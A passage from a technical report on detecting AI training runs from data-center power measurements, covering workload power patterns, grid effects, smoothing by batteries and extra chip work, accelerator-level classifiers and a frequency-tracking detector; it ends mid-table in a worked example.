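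In a real run, the average cadence can also change, because each step waits for the slowest GPU. Kimpson and colleagues cite three earlier studies of this. In one production cluster, slow components tended to delay a job for its whole duration, not just for occasional steps. In another study, competition for CPUs, overheated GPUs and congested network links cut training speed by tens of per cent for periods from tens of seconds to hours. Meta's developers found that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day as the temperature changed.

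Even the small temperature effect is measurable. At a cadence of 1 Hz, a change of 1–2% moves the peak by 0.01–0.02 Hz, which is three to six times the resolution of a five-minute recording. A 20% slowdown moves the peak from 1 Hz to 0.8 Hz. If the slowdown happens halfway through the recording, the spectrum has two shorter peaks instead of one tall one, and a search for a single sharp frequency may miss both.

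Kimpson and colleagues therefore add a slow drift to Ko and Zhu's model. The cadence becomes f₀ × g(i), and the factor g changes from one cycle to the next according to

g(i) − 1 = (1 − θ) × [g(i−1) − 1] + ε(i)

Here ε is a small random change, and θ, which they set at 0.02, determines how quickly the cadence returns to normal. Each cycle keeps 98% of the previous cycle's deviation, so a disturbance mostly fades after about 50 cycles. At 1 Hz that is less than a minute, much shorter than some of the slowdowns in the studies they cite. They test a range of values for the size of the drift, which they do not derive from a measured run either. The formula is useful for testing whether a method can follow a changing cadence, but it does not predict how far a particular cluster's cadence will move.

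### How fine-tuning differs

Fine-tuning also changes a model's parameters, so it is a form of training, usually on less data and fewer chips. Ko and Zhu give it a longer high-power phase than a large training run because, with fewer GPUs to synchronise, communication takes up less of each cycle. In their model, fine-tuning has deeper dips but lower total power. The frequencies of the two workloads overlap between 0.5 and 0.7 Hz, so frequency alone could not separate them in that range.

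Ko and Zhu expect the power swings to fade late in a fine-tuning job and attribute this to lower learning rates. This explanation is doubtful, because a lower learning rate makes each parameter update smaller without reducing the arithmetic or communication in a step. Their model covers only the earlier stage of the job.

Two teams could fine-tune the same model and get different power patterns because their software differs. In the Llama-2 tests, for example, Vercellino and colleagues saved GPU memory by moving part of the job's data to the servers' main memory and fetching it when needed. Power varied rapidly, with occasional periods of low activity, partly because the GPUs had to wait for these transfers as well as for one another.

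### How inference differs

Inference can use as much power as training without making the whole site's power rise and fall in the same way, because nothing synchronizes the separate groups of chips. Even within one group, power varies irregularly. Processing a prompt briefly draws more power than generating the answer, and serving software usually combines requests from many users and adds or removes them at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing.

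A 2023 study by Pratyush Patel and colleagues compared power use in cloud data centers with the maximum rating. According to Vercellino and colleagues, it found only about 3% headroom in training but about 21% in inference. Inference had more headroom because individual servers, which also had high peaks, reached them at different times. The study covers older models and hardware, but its explanation still applies to work that the chips do not synchronise.

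Vercellino and colleagues tested inference by running Llama-3 70B on one server with four H100s and sending it a steady stream of requests for three minutes at a time. At 25 requests a second, power levelled off, apart from some sudden drops, at about 2.8 kW, which is 80% of the rated maximum for the server's processors and GPUs. A heavily used inference server can therefore have a fairly steady load, even though each request has distinct phases.

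Kimpson and colleagues designed their own model of the inference load because Ko and Zhu did not provide one. It combines a constant load, random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, short pulses for incoming prompts, and a slower variation for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some parts of the network and so divide the work unevenly. The model's structure follows how serving software operates, but they chose the sizes of the fluctuations themselves. They deliberately made the fluctuations large by treating the whole load as one serving system. In a real building with many independent systems, the fluctuations would partly cancel.

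A daily rhythm in power demand is not a reliable sign of inference, because sites that run many separate training jobs can have one too. Vercellino and colleagues combined their server measurements with records of requests to Microsoft's cloud service to simulate a year at a 1 MW inference site. Demand followed users' activity, rising after 9 a.m. and falling after 10 p.m., and it was higher on weekdays. They also simulated a 10 MW site that ran many separate training and fine-tuning jobs, based partly on job records from Shanghai AI Lab. Demand there also had a daily rhythm, because people submitted more jobs after 8 a.m.

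The size of the daily power changes did not distinguish the two sites either. When jobs or requests occupied 40% of the servers on average, peak power was 2.04 times the mean at the inference site and 2.06 times the mean at the training site. At 80%, the ratios were 1.21 and 1.24. The simulation used one-minute steps, so it could not include the once-a-second cycles that are a much better sign of training. It also did not include a single large run that occupied a whole site for weeks, which would be less likely to follow the working day.

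### Oscillations caused by power electronics

The equipment that supplies power to the computers can also produce a regular pattern. Uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which keep servers running during an outage, and the power supplies inside servers use fast electronic controls to regulate their current. These controls can interact with each other or with the grid and start to oscillate. The frequency of this oscillation depends on the equipment and the electrical network, not on the length of a training step.

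Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) analysed several months of synchrophasor data on a 14.7–14.8 Hz oscillation from a data center in Dominion's grid. In their review, Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe an episode of about two hours in which a 10–11 Hz oscillation lost its damping and grew into the sustained one. The data center's owner confirmed that the input stage of its UPS units caused the oscillation. A voltage sag every second had helped to excite it. That interval would fit a training run, but Cheerla and Yogarathnam do not identify what produced the sag.

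In an older case, Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that unwanted frequency components appeared at 49 and 71 Hz at a Meta data center in 2017. Shah's *Data Center Power System Architectures and Modeling Considerations* dates the problem to 2018 and gives a frequency of 11 Hz. The frequencies agree because an 11 Hz swing in a 60 Hz supply appears as components 11 Hz above and below 60 Hz. Meta resolved the problem in 2020 and wrote electrical specifications for its equipment to prevent a recurrence.

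Both oscillations are much faster than a typical training cadence, but a slow meter could make them look like one. If a meter took two instantaneous readings a second, aliasing would make a 14.7 Hz oscillation appear at 0.7 Hz, in the middle of the expected range for training. Averaging each reading over half a second would reduce the oscillation to about 4% of its amplitude. A meter between the UPS and the racks could also help, since an oscillation in the UPS's input stage should be much weaker there, while the training cadence would remain. This second meter would not have helped in the Meta case, because the oscillation there involved the servers' own power supplies and reached the racks.

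## What do batteries and power smoothing do to the pattern?

Power smoothing is any hardware or software that evens out fast changes in a site's power draw. Data-center operators have ordinary reasons to use it, since it protects the grid and helps the site meet its connection rules. But it also weakens the regular power swings from training that a verifier would look for at a grid-side meter.

### Why operators smooth power

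Generators have to match demand at every moment, but most change their output slowly. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University paper on a battery-based filter, gives the example of a 40 MW training cluster whose power falls at up to 193.7 MW per second after a fault. It compares this with a good 200 MW gas turbine, which may change its output by only 0.5 MW per second. Nvidia estimates that power plants take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

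Even small regular swings can do harm, because parts of the grid resonate. Choukse and colleagues place the resonances of long transmission lines below 1 Hz, those between neighbouring generators at 1–2.5 Hz, and those of turbine shafts from 7 Hz to above 100 Hz. Most training cadences fall in the two lower ranges. In January 2019 a faulty generating unit in Florida set off an oscillation of about 200 MW that stopped only when the unit went offline. Jensen and colleagues give its frequency as 0.25 Hz, or one cycle every four seconds. A training run with large batches could produce the same frequency. Jensen and colleagues report damage to generators hundreds of miles away, whereas Choukse and colleagues report no serious disruption.

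CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), from California's grid operator, warns that fast changes in power draw could also add mechanical wear to generators across western North America by frequently triggering their automatic corrections.

### Current limits on ramps and oscillations

Few rules yet limit power cycles as fast as a training step, and Southern Company's are the most specific. Besides the 10 MW limit between 0.1 and 5 Hz, Cheerla and Yogarathnam report a 2.5 MW limit between 5 and 55 Hz. Fuller's presentation for the company, *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective* (2026), links the lower band to oscillations within and between grid regions and the upper band to twisting in turbine shafts.

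A site can comply with such a limit and still show a clear, regular pattern. The 100 MW training job in the earlier example, which drops to 70 MW while its chips synchronise, produces a 1 Hz wave about 16 MW high. If the limit applies to that height, the operator only has to reduce it by about 40%, which leaves a regular 10 MW wave.

Other rules concern slower changes or are unfinished:

- CAISO proposes a maximum average ramp of 20 MW per minute, measured over ten minutes. That allows a change of 200 MW in ten minutes, so a 30 MW swing every second would pass. The proposal is not in force, and CAISO is still working on separate limits for faster cycles.
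- A 2025 draft from Alberta's grid operator, which Jensen and colleagues cite, limits the change in each second to a share of the site's contracted capacity.
- The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) adopted its first reliability standards for computing loads in October 2026. They are not yet enforceable, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. Separate NERC guidance suggests that connection rules could cap the size of oscillations at each frequency, as You, Lou and Yang (2026), in *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations*, recount.

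*Large Load Performance Requirements* (Rashwan and Meridji, 2026) urges utilities to settle such rules soon because applying them to finished sites is expensive and technically difficult. Many new data centers may therefore have smoothing equipment from the start, so a verifier could not treat its presence as a sign of concealment.

### Extra work on the chips

The quickest method to deploy is software that keeps the chips busy. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly, which monitors each GPU, starts extra matrix multiplications when activity drops, and backs off when the training job needs the chip again. Firefly could raise a GPU's power to its rated maximum, so in principle it can fill the dips in power completely, but it uses some of the chip's memory and computing capacity and slows the training job.

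The main drawback of software filling is that it uses electricity for useless arithmetic. On an old server with two Titan X GPUs, Jensen and colleagues found that a program of this kind used roughly a fifth more energy than a battery system smoothing the same job. A crash in the extra work can also bring down the training job.

Nvidia's GB200 smooths its power draw using the chip's own power controller. The operator sets a minimum power level, how fast power can rise and fall, and how long the chip should hold the minimum after its work ends. When Choukse and colleagues simulated this feature on their trace from H100 servers, with the minimum at 90% of rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%. The feature also wears out with use, so the chip tracks its total use over the chip's lifetime.

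The 90% minimum is the highest available, and the chip can briefly overshoot to 110%, so power can still vary by at least 20% of its rated value. For a 100 MW job, that is 20 MW, which would break a 10 MW limit. But the overshoots last only about 50 milliseconds, and the chip keeps its one-second average within its rating, so a one-second training cycle would mostly move between 90% and 100%. If the whole load in the 100 MW example behaved this way, the swing would shrink from 30 to 10 MW and the 1 Hz wave from about 16 to 5.4 MW.

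### Storage in racks

Storage can fill the dips without wasting power on extra work. It charges when the chips draw less than average and discharges when they draw more. Nvidia's GB300 racks contain capacitors for this purpose, but Jensen and colleagues note that these cover only changes of up to about 60 milliseconds. The racks rely on power caps and extra work for longer changes.

Jensen and colleagues' design, EasyRider, puts a battery and an electrical filter between the rack and its supply. When sensors detect a change in the rack's power, analogue circuits adjust the battery's current to oppose it, without any software. They tested a 10 kW prototype with a load that followed a power trace recorded during training. The load changed abruptly, but the power drawn from the supply never changed faster than 10% of the rated maximum per second. The paper on the active filter appears to describe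 the same prototype, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence. A GB300 rack draws more than ten times as much power as the prototype can deliver.

The filter's design equation gives an upper limit on how much of a regular swing gets through. It has the same form as the earlier formula for cooling systems, with a response time of 10 seconds:

| Time for one full rise and fall | Most of the swing left on the grid side |
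|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.6% |
| 5 seconds | 8% |
| 22 seconds | 33% |
| 1 minute | 69% |
| 3 minutes | 94% |

The 16 MW wave would shrink to about 0.25 MW, but slower changes in power would shrink much less. The 22-second pattern in the H100 trace could still reach the grid at up to a third of its original size. Pauses of a minute or more for checkpoints or faults would remain visible, though the power would fall and rise more gradually.

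The prototype's parts cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that price, smoothing 100 MW would cost $35 million. Jensen and colleagues estimate the cost at less than 1.25% of the price of a GB200 rack. Each cycle uses very little of the battery's capacity, so a battery-ageing model predicts a long life of about 60 years on one measured H100 trace and about a decade on a trace with deeper and more frequent swings.

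### Storage for a whole site

A simulation by You and colleagues added a battery and a supercapacitor where a data center connects to the grid. The supercapacitor handled fast changes and the battery slower ones. In a model of the grid in the north-eastern United States, the equipment reduced the frequency disturbance at every monitored generator by more than 80%. The worst disturbance fell from 15.1 to 1.3 thousandths of a hertz. These figures describe the generators' response, so they cannot be converted directly into the size, in megawatts, of the power swings left at the meter. Cheerla and Yogarathnam caution that researchers have mostly evaluated such remedies on facility models that nobody has checked against measurements.

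Jensen and colleagues prefer rack storage to a site battery, partly because a site battery leaves the power swings in the building's internal wiring. The owner also has to size the battery for the full site in advance, and a single failure could expose the grid to the whole swing. The internal swings help a verifier, because meters inside the building can still record them.

### How much energy it takes to flatten a 30 MW swing

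The 100 MW job averages 90.25 MW over each one-second cycle. To hold the grid supply at that average, storage has to provide 9.75 MW during the 0.675-second high phase and absorb 20.25 MW during the 0.325-second low phase. The energy involved is

9.75 MW × 0.675 s = 20.25 MW × 0.325 s ≈ 6.6 megajoules

That is 1.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The site uses about 90,000 kWh in an hour, about 49,000 times as much. The store can be small because it covers only the difference from the average power, and does so for less than a second before switching between charging and discharging. A six-second cycle of the same shape would need six times the energy, or 11 kWh.

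The equipment must still handle the full charging power of about 20 MW, and it repeats the cycle 3,600 times an hour. About 6.6 MWh passes through the store each hour. If a tenth of that is lost, the site uses about 0.7% more energy. Filling the dips with extra work instead would raise the site's average power by nearly 11%, from 90.25 to 100 MW.

Start-up and shutdown need much more storage than the regular cycles do. When power drops from one steady level to another, the prototype's control method stores energy equal to ten seconds of the difference. For a drop of 80 MW, that is 800 megajoules, or 222 kWh. Choukse and colleagues therefore suggest using storage for the regular cycles and the chips' own controls for the rare large ramps.

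### What a meter on the grid side can still measure

Storage hides the timing of the chips' work far better than it hides their energy use. Over any period,

metered energy = energy used by the equipment + storage losses + change in stored energy

The last term matters mainly over short periods. Jensen and colleagues fitted their prototype with a deliberately oversized 7.4 kWh battery. A 90 MW site with batteries in the same proportion would store about 67 MWh, enough to run it for 45 minutes. If the batteries went from full to empty, the metered energy would be about 3% too low over a day but only 0.03% too low over 90 days. A verifier could correct for this by reading the batteries' charge at the start and end of the period.

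Extra work on the chips causes a different error, because it uses energy without advancing the training run. In Choukse and colleagues' simulation, it increased energy use by 10.5%, so a verifier who attributed all the energy to training would overestimate the run's computation by 10.5%. Firefly's multiplications are real operations, so they would count under an agreement that limits everything the hardware executes.

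The cadence may survive partial smoothing. In their facility study, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a supply path that suppressed a narrow band of frequencies. Removing half of the swing lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points, but removing 90–100% at 1.0–1.2 Hz lowered it from nearly 100% to between 45% and 63%. A rack battery suppresses a much wider range of frequencies, including the irregular changes that inference causes near 1 Hz, so training might still stand out until meter noise or unsmoothed equipment masked it. The study did not test detection in that case or model storage large enough to flatten the load completely, which Kimpson and colleagues accept would erase the pattern at an upstream meter.

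### Moving the meter past the storage

If storage smooths the load completely, Kimpson and colleagues propose moving the meter to between the storage and the accelerators, or adding a second one there, because the load still rises and falls at that point. A verifier could also meter the storage itself, which can flatten the load only by charging and discharging at the training cadence. In the 100 MW example, the storage meter's reading would alternate between 9.75 MW discharging and 20.25 MW charging. This is the same 30 MW swing as the job's, without the 90 MW of steady power that a building meter also records. With synchronised meters on the grid feed and the storage, a verifier could also add the two flows to recover the load behind them, apart from losses.

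Both placements are practical when the storage serves a whole site or a row of racks. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier also needs meters there, closer to the chips than Kimpson and colleagues assume. A site with 100 MW of IT equipment would have about 700 racks at 140 kW each. A large run makes the power draw of all its racks rise and fall together, so metering a random sample of racks might be enough to detect a run that occupies most of the site, but the sample could miss a smaller run. Storage inside racks may also become common for other reasons. Jensen and colleagues expect the next generation of racks to carry batteries for power cuts, and they suggest that later versions of their design could use the same batteries for smoothing.

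The verifier therefore has to know where all the storage is, including capacitors in power supplies and batteries that the operator describes as backup. It could learn this from electrical drawings and inspections. Choukse and colleagues recommend that operators install fast monitoring throughout the data center to check for dangerous frequencies in real time. Such a system would collect much of the data a verifier needs, but the operator would own the system.

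When the chips fill the gaps themselves with extra work, moving the meter does not help, because even a probe on the accelerator's supply cable records the filled-in pattern. The GB200's 90% limit would leave part of the cycle visible, and software such as Firefly may leave brief dips because it must pause regularly to check whether the main job needs the chip. Kimpson and colleagues' detector still found every simulated training run when they raised the power of the low phase, but they have not tested it on real GPUs running smoothing software. If the filling were perfect, no power meter could recover the cadence, and the verifier would need other evidence, such as the traffic between chips or a re-run of the declared work.

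## Can a probe on one accelerator tell training from inference?

Batteries and filters upstream of an accelerator do not smooth the current in its own supply cable, so a probe there can record changes that never reach the building's meter. The verifier must then infer from the recording what the chip was doing. Researchers do this with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new recordings to categories. Several teams have tried the method on supercomputers whose operators had no reason to disguise their workloads.

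### Identifying jobs on supercomputers

Supercomputer centres want to know what their users run, partly because some users abuse the machines. In 2014, researchers used a National Science Foundation supercomputer to mine electronic currency. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) recounts that case and tests a way to detect such abuse. Copos and Peisert put one sensor on the power supply to a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and ran a set of scientific test programs 50 times each. They then used a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to identify the program from a few seconds of readings. When each program ran alone, the forest identified three of ten perfectly, but it recognised another only 3% of the time. Programs with a nearly flat power draw were the hardest to identify because they had no pattern to learn.

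*Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the approach with meters at the wall sockets of a single IBM server. It reports macro-F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false ones and weight every category equally. The classifier scored 98% on six programs with fixed settings and 85% on versions that used a different method of parallel computing and a varying number of parallel processes. Giving each number of processes its own label improved the result, so one program can have several power patterns.

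Power patterns can also go out of date. In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) sorted about 60,000 jobs from the Summit supercomputer into 119 groups by the shape of their power draw. A classifier trained on nine months of jobs put 87% of the next week's jobs in the right group, but only 49% of those from the next three months. The groups don't identify which program was running, and the readings are ten-second averages, which would smooth out a training cycle that repeats about once a second.

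All three teams worked with known programs or known shapes. A verifier has a broader task because it must recognise the training of a model it has never seen.

### 930 recordings from one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attempted this with the fast probe mentioned earlier. They clamped it around the auxiliary power cable of one Nvidia H200 NVL, a plug-in accelerator card, and made five-second recordings at about ten million samples a second. The chip repeated a single job throughout each recording.

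The 930 recordings consist of:

- 170 of inference, ten for each of 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.
- 510 of training, ten for each model in each of three forms. Full fine-tuning changes all the parameters, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes only a small fraction of them, and gradient accumulation processes several small batches before each update.
- 250 of non-AI work, ten for each of 25 jobs. These include sorting, copying memory, Fourier transforms and bare matrix multiplication, as well as an idle chip.

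The classifier is a random forest with two stages. The first separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates training from inference among the recordings the first labels as AI. Both use 30 properties of the recording, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band. None depends on the absolute size of the current, so the classifier cannot label a job as training merely because it draws a lot of power.

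The probe responds only to frequencies above 34 Hz, so it can't directly detect a training cycle that repeats about once a second. But the current also carries a fast ripple, whose strength rises and falls as the chip moves through the cycle. The classifier calculates the ripple's strength every two milliseconds and uses it to measure how regularly the work repeats.

To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups, fitted the classifier to four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had served as the test set. It put 97% of recordings in the right category, with a macro-F1 score of 95.5%. A classifier that labeled every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

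The 97% applies only to prompt processing, because none of the inference recordings include text generation. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a language model with eight billion parameters on an AMD accelerator and found that about a second of prompt processing alternated with about two seconds of generation, which had a very different power pattern. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of GPU power recordings, likewise describes steady serving as repeated swings between the two phases.

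Gargiulo and Kulp also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. For the gradient-accumulation runs, they chose the number of small batches so that a full cycle fit into five seconds. A cycle in a large run can take longer, like the six-second step calculated earlier for a batch of 16 million tokens, and some five-second recordings of such a run would fall between two updates.

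### Why the update is recognisable

Inference runs only forward passes, while training adds a backward pass and a parameter update. The backward pass uses mostly the same kind of arithmetic as the forward pass, but the update is a different kind of work.

For most of the models, Gargiulo and Kulp used batches of eight texts with 512 tokens each, or 4,096 tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, each parameter then takes part in about 8,200 operations in the forward pass and 16,400 in the backward pass, if the model uses all its parameters for every token. The update needs only a few operations per parameter, but the chip must still read each parameter and its gradient from memory and write the result back. The update's speed is therefore probably limited by memory rather than arithmetic, which leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time.

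In the recordings, the update appears as a short period when the current is quieter and more of its ripple is at low frequencies. The three phases of training differ most clearly below 200 Hz. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that the update does more than any other phase to make training recognisable.

Slow signals also explain why the classifier does not need ten million samples a second. In every phase, typically at least 98.5% of the signal's power was below 20,000 Hz. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 samples a second, which still captured frequencies up to about 19,000 Hz. Accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. The lowest accuracy, 92.1%, came at twice that sampling rate, so part of the variation is probably chance.

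A verifier could therefore use a cheaper digitiser and store far less data. But 38,000 samples a second is almost 4,000 times the rate that Kimpson and colleagues expect from a meter for racks or whole facilities, so these results do not show that a verifier could recognise an update from a building meter's readings.

### Nine slow readings instead of one fast one

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors and counters built into Nvidia GPUs. Readings taken once a second covered the chip's power, temperature, utilisation, two clock speeds, memory use, memory activity, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server. The dataset has about 117 GPU-hours from 1,404 runs, including image models, language models, scientific programs, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

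| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Supply current, from an outside probe | Nine readings from inside the chip |
| Readings per second | About 10 million | 1 |
| Hardware | One H200 NVL | Nine GPU types, with up to eight GPUs in a server |
| Length of each sample | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Categories | Training, inference, non-AI work | Training, everything else |
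| Accuracy | 97% | 98.2% |

The two accuracy figures come from different jobs and different categories, so comparing them does not show which method is better. The second classifier also uses nine readings, only one of which is power. It can use how memory fills up at the start of a job, or the traffic between the chip and the server, and a current probe measures neither directly. Its 98.2% accuracy is therefore not an estimate of what a power meter could achieve.

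Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless consider power an especially useful signal, because training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on them. That ratio is of limited use to a verifier who does not know how many tokens the chip processed, because running inference on three times as many tokens could use a similar amount of energy.

A classifier needs data on how a chip's activity changes over time, because how intensively the chip is computing at one moment is not enough to identify training. On an H100, Rahman and Tajdari compared the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in training with the ratio in 286 variants of non-training jobs. In 101 of those variants, the ratio fell within the training range. Prompt processing for language models matched training almost exactly in some cases.

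They also checked the chip's power readings against a smart plug on a desktop computer. For ordinary jobs, an extra watt on the chip's sensor corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall, although the fitted line was typically off by 38 watts. The built-in sensor therefore follows real power reasonably well when nobody tampers with it. But an operator could fake readings that pass through its own software, so a follow-up project described in Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* plans to use separate sensors.

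The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples that were not training. At a site with 10,000 chips on permitted work, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms every 30 seconds. A verifier could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but this would help less if the errors came from particular jobs that resemble training, since those jobs would keep triggering alarms.

When the researchers disguised training in ways the classifiers had not encountered, detection in the hardest cases fell to 48–88% with the probe and 43% with the on-chip readings. An additional check for the update raised the probe's detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises in the probe study reduced training throughput by 28–69%.

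### Do the classifiers work on someone else's recordings?

A verifier would probably fit a classifier in its own laboratory and then use it at the operator's site, where both the hardware and the jobs may differ.

When Rahman and Tajdari fitted their classifier to eight GPU types and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4% of the time. Fitting it to a single type of data-center GPU still gave more than 90% accuracy on the others. Classifiers fitted to one consumer GPU did much worse, often scoring below 50% on data-center GPUs. Many of the same programs ran on several GPU types, so the classifier had probably been fitted to most of the test programs already. When the researchers left out one ordinary program at a time, accuracy averaged 97.6%, though the remaining programs still came from the same collection.

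Kimpson ran a more demanding test in November 2026, with programs that Gargiulo and Kulp had not written. The new recordings came from the same type of card and probe, but the model had only 168 million parameters, and inference included text generation. Kimpson used Gargiulo and Kulp's published data to fit both versions of their classifier. The ordinary version was fitted to the 930 recordings described above, and the hardened version to those plus 680 recordings of disguised training.

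| New recordings | Flagged as training by the ordinary version | Flagged as training by the hardened version |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 100% | 100% |
| Text generation | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt processing | 2.4% | 100% |
| Three mixed runs of training and inference | 100% in two runs, 0% in the third | 100% in all three |

Both versions classified all ordinary training and text generation correctly, even though neither had learned from examples of generation. But the hardened version flagged all prompt processing as training, and the ordinary version missed one of the mixed runs completely. The errors on prompt processing are surprising because it was the only kind of inference in the original collection.

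An average over all inference would have hidden this failure. Only one in six inference samples was prompt processing, so the hardened version's overall false-alarm rate was 16.7%, within the 20% Kimpson allowed. On a chip that spent half its time processing prompts, the same classifier would raise false alarms about half the time.

The test itself has weaknesses. Kimpson had to rebuild the classifiers at a lower sampling rate and with 25 properties instead of 30. On Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, the rebuilt version reached only 90.8% accuracy, compared with the 97% they reported. The two sets of equipment also filtered high frequencies differently.

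Those differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kimpson made another 300 recordings to Gargiulo and Kulp's design, using the same GPU and probe as the test recordings, and fitted a third classifier to them. This classifier also flagged all prompt processing, and it detected less than 1% of the mixed run that the ordinary version had missed. A classifier fitted to examples of the test model's own prompt processing flagged only 4% of that processing.

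The main obstacle therefore seems to be unfamiliar jobs rather than unfamiliar equipment, although this evidence comes from one small model on one card. A verifier's classifier would have to handle far more variety in a data center that serves many models. The verifier could collect examples of every kind of work at the site, or compare new readings only with recordings of declared work, the approach Kimpson mainly set out to test.

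A classifier that works well today may need regular replacement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as they converge. Some training methods already have one group of chips generate text that another group learns from. A probe on one of the generating chips would record inference, even though the chip was helping to train a model.

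### What one chip cannot show about a cluster

A verifier may correctly detect training with a probe and still not know whether the training matters. One H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The probe would detect training whether the chip was fine-tuning a small model for a permitted purpose or was one of 50,000 in a forbidden run. To tell these cases apart, the verifier has to know how many other chips are working on the same model, and for how long.

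The pattern may also differ in a large run, because a single-chip experiment has none of the dips that occur while GPUs wait for one another. Those dips could improve a classifier's accuracy if its training data included them, but could otherwise cause errors.

The update could be much harder to see when it is split across many chips. If 16,000 chips trained a model with 405 billion parameters and divided the update equally, each would update about 25 million parameters, at least 150 times fewer than in any of Gargiulo and Kulp's full fine-tuning runs. The quiet stretch that made training recognisable on one chip would be correspondingly shorter. Nobody has published probe recordings from such a run, so it is unclear whether other features would still distinguish training from inference.

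The on-chip study is somewhat encouraging for larger groups. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of their multi-GPU training, partly because chips that exchange data leave additional traces in the readings. But they tested at most eight GPUs in one server, and their classifier had access to signals other than power. They did not test training across several servers, which relies on different kinds of connections.

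The probe also has to clamp onto a power cable that serves only one accelerator. The H200 NVL has such a cable, but accelerators in large training systems often sit on a shared board without separate cables. Kimpson points out that even on the H200 NVL, the probe misses any current that the card draws through its slot in the server.

A verifier would not need a probe on every chip to find a large run. If a run occupied a tenth of a site's chips, 50 probes placed at random would include at least one chip from the run more than 99% of the time. But with a false-alarm rate of 3%, the same 50 probes would also flag one or two chips doing permitted work in a typical check. Separate five-second recordings would not show whether the flagged chips belonged to one run.

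Recording several chips at the same time could help, because chips in one synchronised run should slow down and speed up together. Another option is to measure the chips' combined power, as Kimpson and colleagues do in their simulation of a whole facility.

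## Can a meter on the building's supply detect a large training run?

In their facility study, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a verifier could find a large training run in the power record of a whole data center. They had no recordings from a working facility, so they simulated five-minute records. A single training run accounted for 90% of the site's peak AI power in one set of records, and inference replaced it in the other. Eight smaller jobs, four of training and four of fine-tuning, shared the remaining 10% in both sets. The detector had to tell the two sets apart without knowing the large run's cadence in advance.

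### How the path-tracking detector works

The detector looks for a regular wave whose frequency may change slowly. Engineers developed the method for passive sonar, which listens for sounds without sending any out, and physicists later adapted it to search for gravitational waves. *Hidden Markov model tracking of continuous gravitational waves from a neutron star* (2016) uses it to follow the faint signal of a spinning star whose rotation rate wanders. A training run poses a similar problem, because its cadence drifts too.

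Kimpson and colleagues apply the method to a meter's record in five steps:

1. They subtract the record's average power, which removes the effect of any steady load.
2. They cut the record into frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the one before. A five-minute record gives 36 frames.
3. They convert each frame into a frequency spectrum with bins 1/16 Hz, or 0.0625 Hz, wide. They keep the 23 bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, which cover the model's training cadences of 0.5–1.5 Hz with some margin.
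4. They divide the strength of each bin by the median strength in its frame and take the natural logarithm. The result is the contrast, L. A bin at the median has a contrast of 0, and one ten times as strong has a contrast of 2.3. This scaling stops a general rise in activity from looking like a regular wave.
5. They choose one bin in each frame so that the path through the frames has the highest total contrast, after a charge for every change of bin.

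The average over all frames is the detector's score:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the path's bin in frame j, and the maximum is over all possible paths. The penalty for moving by one bin is λ, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. The path can therefore follow a cadence that drifts by about 0.0625 Hz every eight seconds, if the peak is strong enough to outweigh the penalty.

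Longer frames would separate more closely spaced frequencies, but the cadence would also change more within each frame. In the model, random variation in step length already spreads a 1 Hz peak over about 0.06 Hz, so bins much narrower than 0.0625 Hz would help little.

The verifier declares that training is present if V exceeds a threshold. No formula gives the right threshold, so Kimpson and colleagues scored simulated records without a large run and chose the value that only 1% of them exceeded, about 0.91. The program always finds a best path, even through noise. In one inference record, that path connected chance fluctuations and scored 0.73.

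### A small example worked by hand

An invented grid with three bins and four frames is enough to show the calculation. Suppose that the three bins in the first frame have strengths of 27, 2 and 1.34. The median is 2, so the contrasts are ln(27/2) = 2.6, ln(2/2) = 0 and ln(1.34/2) = −0.4. The other frames give:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 Hz | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
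| 0.94 Hz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| 1.00 Hz | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 2.3 |

The program works from left to right and keeps only the best total with which a path can reach each cell:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
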